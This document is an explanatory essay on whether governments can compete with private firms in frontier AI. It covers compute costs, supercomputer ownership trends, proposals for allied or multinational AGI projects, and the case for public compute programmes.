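# Can governments compete with private firms in frontier AI? Capital costs, public compute and public research

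## What frontier AI costs and who owns the machines

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. In 2026 these are mainly the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, most of them American, build them on machines that combine very large numbers of specialised chips. As late as mid-2023, the most powerful known machine of this kind belonged to the US government. People in AI policy now disagree about whether governments could build frontier systems themselves or only in partnership with firms, and about what the public would gain from the attempt. The first question is what the machines cost, and people use "cost" to mean several different sums.

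Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that publishes AI industry data, measures it in H100-equivalents. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations (a low-precision kind of arithmetic) a chip can perform per second, divides that by the figure for the H100, a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on rated speed, and the amount of useful work a chip does depends on the job.

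To train a model, a developer connects thousands of chips into a cluster and runs a single computation on it, called a training run, which can last for months. The chips are then used for inference, the computation that produces each of the finished model's answers to users. A popular model needs inference around the clock.

### Four costs that are easy to confuse

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can reasonably be said to have cost $40 million or $800 million, depending on whether you count the amortised cost of the training run or the price of the hardware it ran on. Both figures come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024).

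Amortised cost is the share of the hardware's value that one run uses up, plus the electricity. Chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive, and Cottier and colleagues put the loss at about 28% a year. They estimated what each chip was worth on the day training began and charged the run for the hours it took:

amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (training chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

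Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the annual depreciation rate in the form the approximation needs. A $10,000 chip used for three months of training adds about $800 to the cost of the run. Across 41 frontier models, this cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, a pace that would bring the most expensive run to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Actual growth may have been slower. A chart Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's model database shows roughly a tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, compared with about eighteenfold if the trend had held. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing a more expensive run.

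The $800 million is the purchase price of the cluster. A developer that owns its machines has to find this money before it has a model to sell, so the purchase price measures the barrier to entry better than the amortised cost does. For the runs in the dataset, it was 10 to 100 times the amortised cost. Data centres are usually sized by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware and the rest on buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year when spread over the life of the equipment. The annual cost depends on how soon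 the chips become obsolete, which buyers have to guess. It is $13 billion if the servers last only three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

A developer's yearly compute bill covers everything it runs, including experiments, failed attempts, unreleased models and inference. Final training runs are a small part of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The paper also uses stock-market filings to calculate this share for two much smaller Chinese developers, and finds 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Compute bills have since grown. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users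 explorer* (2026), and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A government that budgeted only for a final training run would cover perhaps a tenth of the research compute behind a model and none of the inference.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The largest figures in the news are for capex by the hyperscalers, the companies that own very large cloud data centres: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their combined AI capex for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of which goes to data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. This total is a poor measure of what one frontier developer needs, because the hyperscalers build for thousands of customers and for their own products. Adding it to the developers' compute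 bills would also count the same machines twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from these companies and their rent helps pay for the capex.

### From Summit to Colossus

The best long record of who has owned the leading machines comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it first ran. They then searched the web in successive twelve-day windows for announcements of such systems, added entries from the Top500 (a long-running public ranking of supercomputers) and from Epoch AI's records of notable models, and checked each candidate by hand. The result is a list of about 500 machines that started up between 2019 and early 2025. These were the leading ones:

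| Leading at | Machine | Owner | AI chips | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US government) | 28,000 | 3,500 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese system | 108,000 | 6,000 | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US government) | 38,000 | 14,600 | 40 MW | $600 million |
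| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | 24,600 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, had more than 50 times the performance of Summit at about 35 times the price. Most of the jump came in the last nine months of the period. Over the whole period, the performance of the ten leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally, while hardware cost and power demand both roughly doubled each year.

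The performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, while that of the leading public systems, those of governments and universities, grew by a factor of 1.9. If both rates held, the performance ratio between the best private machine and the best public one would double about every two years. The private share of total performance in the dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines with mixed ownership or heavy state funding make up the rest.

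Governments kept building in these years. El Capitan, the machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that was the largest known public system in March 2025, cost about $600 million, the same as Frontier. Private budgets passed that figure and kept growing once chatbots and coding assistants had shown that the machines could earn money. Public and private machines also had different purposes. The US Department of Energy designed Summit to serve many branches of science. Governments tend to build a few research machines, while a large technology company may build dozens and use them to serve the public as well as to train models.

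The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's, and adding or removing one large system can shift the shares noticeably. Governments announce their supercomputers, while companies often don't disclose theirs, so the true public share was probably smaller than 15%. The cost figures are rougher. Pilz and colleagues think that nine in ten of them are within a factor of three of the true cost, which is not enough error to close the gap between $600 million and $7 billion. They leave out buildings and power plants, and they suspect that public buyers get larger discounts on hardware.

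If the same trends continued to June 2030, the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power. The facility around it would cost perhaps another $90 billion. Pilz and colleagues thought developers could get the chips and the money, but expected power to be the obstacle, which may push developers to spread a training run over several sites. So far, the buildout seems to be ahead of their projection. They projected a machine of 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was around that size by the end of 2025. The comparison is loose because the two counts use different number formats. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also suggests that growth is ahead of the projection. It reports that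 the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Who owns the chips now, and who uses them

For its more recent estimates, Epoch AI instead adds up the AI chips that the main vendors have sold and estimates how many went to each buyer, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. This method covers most of the world's stock, about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but provides less detail about individual machines.

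The five hyperscalers own 71% of that stock by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together hold just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

These figures have no separate category for governments. Epoch AI places the US national laboratories under "Other", together with smaller cloud companies and firms that buy chips for themselves. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" category, which covers projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, made up around 15% of the company's AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than states seem to own most of those machines. There is therefore no newer figure directly comparable to the public share that Pilz and colleagues measured. The hyperscalers and China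 have about three quarters of the world's compute, so governments outside China have at most roughly a quarter, which they share with other companies.

Owning compute is also different from using it. Epoch AI's median estimates are that at the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it) 0.62 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together, the five leading developers could use about 6.1 million. Not every chip sold was running yet, but if about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, these developers used a little under two-fifths of them.

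Most AI compute does not serve frontier developers. Some of it runs the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram, and some goes to smaller developers, to image, biology and robotics models, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative and does not expect the situation to last. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold each year, while the world total has roughly tripled. If this difference in growth continued for both of the top two developers, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years.

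In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus was the world's leading machine in March 2025, and the company that built it competes with Anthropic. A developer can evidently reach the frontier on rented machines, and a state that wanted frontier-scale compute could likewise choose between building and renting.

### What it would mean for a government to compete

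Much of the disagreement about governments and frontier AI comes from people using "compete" for aims that differ enormously in price.

The most demanding aim is to build the world's most capable model. A government that wanted this would have to spend something like what OpenAI spends on compute each year, and keep increasing that spending as long as its rivals did.

A second aim is to stay a fixed distance behind the leaders, say a year. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their efforts, but acknowledges that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take significantly more investment than a first model. The plan aims to "reach and then track or even surpass" the frontier by betting on lines of research where scale matters less. Followers have one advantage because they can see which ideas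 worked and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $140 million and $220 million on research compute over twelve months. It is less clear whether they saved by imitation. Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs, and found this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

The third aim is to have enough capacity for public purposes: university research, government services and independent testing of companies' models. *Public compute* is capacity that a government owns, funds or subsidises for such uses, and *public AI* extends the idea to models under public control. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes such efforts by nine governments, including those of India, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China. The leaders' spending hardly matters for this aim. El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's performance,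 or about 44,000 H100-equivalents, which is about one-fortieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That is far too little for the first aim but may be ample for a national research programme.

People disagree about what the high cost of frontier AI means for the role of the state. Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) report in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* that some stakeholders think governments must coordinate the enormous investments ahead, while others think the private sector can raise the money itself.

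Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the cost of frontier AI strengthens the case for state involvement. Writing in 2024, he expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need a five-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which only the richest companies and states could afford. Among the projects still feasible at that cost, he prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and firms to one led by a technology giant or a single country, for reasons of safety and legitimacy as much as money. He says the argument weakens if more compute stops producing better models, or if developers find much cheaper ways to train them.

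Lockwood (2024) takes the opposite view in *A critique of the call for public AI*, writing that the public sector cannot "create its own shadow version of what the AI industry has collectively done". His argument is only partly about money. Industry, governments and universities have all contributed to a common base of open-source software, and he thinks public AI is wrong to treat private partners as a contamination. Physical scale also shuts out many states. AI data centres drawing 30 gigawatts would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, although each country could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites.

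The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they can hold for different countries. The United States or a group of allies may still be able to afford what Britain alone cannot. The weaker part of Belfield's argument is his inference from high costs to government involvement. The field has narrowed much as he expected, but the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were all private companies, each with more than three times what Colossus had offered nine months earlier. High costs bring governments in only if private capital runs out before public money does, and we can't tell from the cost alone which will run out first.

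## The case that frontier AI will need governments

Belfield gives the fullest account of how rising costs could bring governments into frontier AI. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. For each generation of models, he estimates the cost of the training run and the price of the computing cluster, which is usually about ten times higher.

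| Generation | Training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion |

Everything after GPT-4 was a prediction when he wrote in September 2024. The names refer to model sizes, and the products OpenAI has since released under those names may not match those sizes.

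As clusters cost more, fewer organisations can pay for them. Universities, open-source groups and start-ups drop out first, because they cannot raise billions of dollars. Almost all companies drop out next. The oil company Exxon and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC each have capital budgets of around $20–30 billion a year, and some of the largest corporate projects, such as oil fields and gas terminals, have cost $20–50 billion. Spending hundreds of billions on one cluster would be one of the biggest corporate investments ever, which Belfield calls "betting the company". Outside China, he expects only Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and their partner AI developers to keep competing. The alternatives are a single national government, or a group of allied governments working with firms.

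On these figures, governments become indispensable only for the trillion-dollar cluster in the last row of the table. Belfield accepts that the largest companies might manage a cluster costing hundreds of billions. He thinks a trillion-dollar cluster would probably be beyond them, but he calls the prospect of one speculative and takes it from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Below a trillion dollars, high costs narrow the field to governments and a few very large companies, so the case for choosing governments has to rest on something other than cost.

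### From CERN to the F-35

Proposals for countries to share the cost are often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some of the proposed projects would do AI research in general, while others would work only on AI safety or on socially useful applications. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals, explicitly inspired by CERN, for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. That would be at most €20 billion a year, less than half of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Belfield has in mind a more expensive project, which would build the largest clusters and train frontier models on them.

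Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN works well for funding. Beyond a certain point, physicists could make progress only with bigger particle accelerators. These became too expensive for research groups, then for universities, then for small European countries, so the countries pooled their funds. They paid for one accelerator at a time and could decide on the next after seeing how the last had done. Belfield wants an AI project to grow in the same way, with a decision about a new cluster every one or two years.

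CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion experiment ITER are poor precedents for a joint frontier AI project because of security. They are mainly scientific projects, and rival states take part in all of them. Frontier AI has military uses, and a partner could steal the model. Belfield concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

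Belfield's preferred model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies including Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands share the cost. There are three tiers of partners, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive, which subcontracts they can bid for and how soon they get the aircraft. Belfield puts the initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to the cost of the 2030 cluster he has in mind, and concedes that the programme is notorious for overruns and delays.

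Belfield includes companies in the partnership partly because he doubts that the US government would pay for everything itself. Governments borrowed heavily for the world wars and, to a lesser extent, for the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19, but US administrations have refused to borrow trillions for the move to clean energy and have tried to attract private money instead. He expects them to treat AI the same way. Buying the AI companies at market price would cost trillions, and expropriating them would meet fierce legal and political opposition. Allies would contribute things the United States lacks, above all most of the chip supply chain, which runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

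The partnership would start with a pilot. The governments would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, because other buyers would already have ordered the current one. They would use those chips to build a cluster and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would scale up and then bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Belfield would have chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, rather than ban outside training runs. Eventually they might sell those chips to nobody else until the next generation arrived.

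He ranked this allied project against a private and a purely national one on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | US-led allied | National | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Free of harmful racing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Belfield argues that companies do badly on legitimacy because they would make decisions for all of humanity without anyone's consent, and badly on safety because competition and limited cash push them to release models early. On security, he cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which is roughly enough to stop a criminal gang, and only the top two are meant to hold off a determined state. A national project ranks first on security because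 it could impose security clearances and guarded sites. But it would concentrate power in one government and might alarm other states enough that they threaten conflict. Belfield expects several democracies working together to watch one another and to reassure rivals better than one country could.

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on them. Cost isn't one of the seven properties. The closest is feasibility, where the allied project ranks last and the private project ranks first because several already exist. The gap between the allied and national projects may also be smaller than the numbers imply. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies, and the clusters would be on American soil. The allies' main protection would be that they could leave and withdraw their part of the chip supply chain.

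### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the call for a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024 in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he puts at about 10,000 H100-equivalents and $500 million, and assumes that the largest cluster grows about tenfold every two years. The largest cluster would then cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. By around 2030 it would have 100 million H100-equivalents, cost more than $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, over 20% of US electricity production. He writes of the 2030 cluster, "Perhaps it will take a national consortium."

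That "perhaps" is about as far as he goes in arguing that companies couldn't pay, and on his numbers they could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at practically all intellectual work. He thought in 2024 that developers were willing to spend and that their main difficulty was finding power, land and permits. He also expected AI revenue to lead to more investment. Once a large technology company was earning $100 billion a year from AI, which he guessed might happen by mid-2026, he expected each of the giants to invest hundreds of billions more. He thought a cluster of about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough for AGI.

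His case for the state, in another chapter, *IV. The Project*, concerns superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human. He predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects superintelligence to be a decisive military technology. He thinks no private company could protect it from Chinese intelligence services without extensive government help, and he considers this reason sufficient by itself. He also thinks that a chief executive shouldn't command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period of development.

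Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in suddenly. In early March 2020, American officials were still playing down Covid-19, and within weeks Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research, and it came months late. The government didn't commit fully until the end of 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks an alarming demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories could similarly bring the government in. The leading developers would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He says his main claim is a prediction rather than a recommendation, and he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

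In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations that year, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts orders at the front of suppliers' queues.

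Despite the name, most of the builders would be private contractors. The recommendation doesn't specify a sum or claim that companies are short of capital. The Commission's reason is rivalry with China. It thinks the country that leads in key technologies will shift the balance of power. It also found that the United States was ahead in both AI models and total compute at the time, so the programme would have defended a lead that private companies had largely built.

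*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues from security. It asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and that the stakes are too high to leave things as they are. The claim of penetration goes well beyond the RAND levels that Belfield relies on, because a company can be vulnerable to theft without having been breached. The paper concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

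### A multinational project modelled on Intelsat

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the most detailed design for such a project. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and MacAskill describes it as unfinished work whose details are almost certainly wrong. His model is Intelsat, which countries set up to run communications satellites and in which they held shares.

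The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out would make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the project to have a big enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

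The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company gets the contract, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

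If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States alone would have about 67.5%. The only check left in the voting rules would be the separate agreement of the founders, which is in MacAskill's proposal but not in the draft treaty attached to it. He also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the compute would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

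MacAskill's summary says that members would ban all frontier training runs outside the project. The draft treaty is looser, letting members train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is about 50 times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4. Countries outside the project that accept the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members won't use AI against their sovereignty. Those that refuse would lose all AI-related trade.

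High costs are a problem for this design. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. He thinks governments might find it politically very hard to put that much into one project, which is one reason he wants to start fairly soon. Belfield treats the same cost trend as a reason for governments to get involved. Both could be right, since a training run could cost more than any company can afford and more than a parliament would approve.

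### If companies can pay

The case that frontier AI will need governments includes three claims: that only states can pay for it, that states would build it more safely or legitimately, and that states will step in for security reasons whatever it costs. A reader can accept one of these and reject the other two.

Of these authors, only Belfield comes close to claiming that only states can pay for frontier AI. Companies have already far exceeded the budgets he used for comparison. The hyperscalers' AI capital expenditure for 2026 averages about $140 billion each, roughly five times the upper end of his range for Exxon and TSMC. Goldman Sachs's baseline model implies $765 billion of AI capital expenditure across the industry in the same year. Neither figure shows that one company could buy a trillion-dollar cluster, or that investors will keep paying at this rate.

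The claim that states would be safer or more legitimate developers of frontier AI doesn't depend on who can afford to build it, but it is harder to act on if companies can. If only governments could afford frontier training runs, development would end up in state projects without a ban on private development. If companies can afford them too, a state project is one more competitor unless governments restrict the companies. Belfield would do this by controlling who gets the newest chips, and MacAskill by treaty. Either way, governments would have to stop companies from doing something they can afford and expect to profit from.

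Governments would also have to do the job better than companies. MacAskill worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentration of power. He says in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his note, that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI systems improving their own software will have a fairly modest effect, and that companies will make their models safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

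The claim that states will step in anyway holds up best, because companies rich enough to build superintelligence by themselves would give a government more reason for alarm. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) expects that if a private project builds it first, the host government will intervene, since that government can monitor the company and take control by force. The paper adds that a project set up this way would be hasty and would exclude other countries, and it gives this as a reason to plan a multilateral project in advance.

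But a government can take control without building or paying for anything. It could vet the staff, guard the data centres and decide when a model is released, while private investors kept buying the chips. Aschenbrenner says his government project might amount to a defence contract like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, a description so broad that it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. His more specific predictions, that the leading developers will merge and that Congress will appropriate trillions, are easier to check. He expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast could still prove correct.

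## The case for public compute alongside private firms

Many advocates of public compute want governments to pay for useful computing that the market undersupplies. This costs far less than building the world's best model, which they do not expect a government to do, so their case could hold even if companies keep outspending every state.

### Why researchers are outbid for chips

*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) starts from the economist's idea of a public good. Nobody can keep other people from benefiting from a public good, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Scientific knowledge and Wikipedia are examples. The people who produce such goods can't charge most of those who benefit, so they usually depend on grants or donations.

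Compute is a private good, because a chip that is busy with one job can't do another and its owner can easily turn users away. But scientists increasingly need compute to produce public goods, and they have to buy it in the same market as everyone else. Suppose a university laboratory and an advertising company want the same thousand chips. The company can bid up to the profit it expects to make from them, while the laboratory can bid only up to the size of its grant, even if its results would be worth more to society.

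Independent safety research has the same problem, because a test that uncovers a dangerous flaw helps people who never paid for it. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, call AI safety a public good in which companies invest far too little. The case for public compute is weaker for start-ups, which many public programmes also serve, because they can sell what they make. Nagar and Eaves think American start-ups may be able to rely on private investors.

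In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) measured how far universities have fallen behind industry. From 650 models that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time, they selected the quarter that used the most compute for their period. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the first years of the 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams produced about 81%. The hardware gap was smaller in everyday research. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams.

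Pilz and colleagues found that company machines were growing faster than public ones, so the gap has probably widened since. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to compute, offered the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s in 2025. OpenAI alone had access to about 350 times as much at the end of that year. American researchers have other sources of compute, but Nagar and Eaves think nearly all the main US programmes are too small.

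Academics' share of large models could be falling for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Besiroglu and colleagues name lack of money as a key cause, but add that universities often lack engineers to run big clusters and that academic research is more varied and often needs less compute. They also compared the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where compute-related words in abstracts rose by 10%, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but so would academics choosing topics where companies weren't already working.

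Free models make up for some of the gap. Google openly released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. But running a free model still takes computers and skilled people, as Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) stress for developing countries in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. Chips alone also won't let a university examine a model that its developer keeps private. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend controlled access to company models and outside audits as well as public compute. They would reserve the compute for work that industry neglects, such as research on how large models work internally, or models for tropical diseases and less widely spoken languages.

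### Dependence and democratic control

Sitaraman and Pascal worry about governments depending on a few AI companies. Their example is Starlink, the satellite network controlled by Elon Musk, who acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld service for a Ukrainian attack. An AI supplier could do something similar if its leaders disagreed with government policy. A supplier without competitors can also raise its prices. For most countries, the suppliers are also foreign. In the 2025 Jordan Times column *Governing AI for the public interest*, the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti put the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing at 67%, and warn Britain against leaving crucial infrastructure in foreign hands.

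Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the US government should own and run some data centres, train models on them and hire the staff to do it. This "public option" would exist alongside private services. Even if only government agencies could use it, being able to do the work in-house would give the government more bargaining power with suppliers.

Sitaraman and Pascal would combine public compute with the kind of regulation the United States has applied to railways and telephone networks. American law once barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal producers, because a railway that owned one could overcharge its rivals. Similar rules could separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, and require them to serve all customers on equal terms. Sitaraman and Pascal want both because the government would still buy some AI from companies and would need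 them to compete.

They argue for democratic control because public projects answer to Congress, the courts and the press, while companies answer to shareholders. They concede that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, so they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Some of their other proposals would make oversight harder. For example, if anyone builds superintelligence, they would like public employees to encounter it first, in a closed and classified facility. Such a facility might contain a dangerous system better than a company office would, but the press could report little about what happened there.

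Their safety proposals also go beyond a modest public programme, because they would enable public employees and independent researchers to build frontier models as well as test them. Building these models would bring back the huge costs that public compute is supposed to avoid. Testing models that companies have already trained should cost much less.

Critics of public AI reply that America needs its largest technology companies to stay ahead of China. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that companies without competitors have less reason to innovate, and that what is profitable for a company may not be good for the country. Defenders of large companies often cite Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, but regulators controlled AT&T's prices and imposed public duties on it. In his response to their paper, Lockwood mainly objects that it describes the AI industry inaccurately.

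### Who owns the machines and who gets to use them

Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and sorted public compute into four categories in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

| Family and examples | Who owns the machines | Who decides on access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose direct provision: US Department of Energy, the EU's EuroHPC | Governments and publicly funded laboratories | Public bodies, usually after researchers apply | Computing for many sciences and for sensitive state uses |
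| AI-focused direct provision: Britain's AI Research Resource, NAIRR | Mostly public institutions, often with private partners | The public programme, through its eligibility rules | Chips and technical support suited to AI research |
| Decentralised provision: Chinese city data centres, India's Open Cloud Compute | Cities or private operators | Mostly the local operators, with more central coordination in China | Capacity spread across regions and a wider range of suppliers |
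| Market-based provision: subsidies under the IndiaAI programme | Private companies | The government approves users, who choose the chips or cloud service | Cheaper access for approved users, but no public machines |

Each approach has a weakness. A general-purpose machine may not suit the work people later want to do. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer uses only ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that AI needs, and some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees now consider this a bad bet. AI-focused machines may mainly benefit large technology companies, both as suppliers and as users. Nobody has yet tried decentralised provision with very large investments, and subsidies may send public money to the dominant cloud companies.

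*The Global Rise of Public AI* instead sorts programmes by who builds and directs them, and it includes data and models as well as computing hardware.

In **outsourced provision**, companies own the machines, and the government arranges access through contracts or donations. Under IndiaAI, for example, companies offer discounted computing to approved users for an initial 36 months. The public gets access quickly, but the government learns less about the technology and may strengthen companies that already dominate the market.

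In a networked collaboration, universities, research institutes and non-profits design the machines and decide how to share them, while the state provides much of the money. New York's Empire AI works this way, with its computing centre at the University at Buffalo. The public gets more trained researchers and research that may never make a profit, but a network would need long-term funding and close coordination to rival companies.

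In **state-corporate fusion**, the machines belong to companies in which the state or its rulers hold a stake, as in China and the United Arab Emirates. Company managers and political leaders direct the work together. The state gains influence over what the companies build, but it is hard to tell whether the public or the investors benefit.

A **public option** is a service that the government owns and runs. Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure is open to public researchers and companies working on AI. Users can get compute without a private supplier setting the terms, provided the government keeps paying for new equipment and skilled staff.

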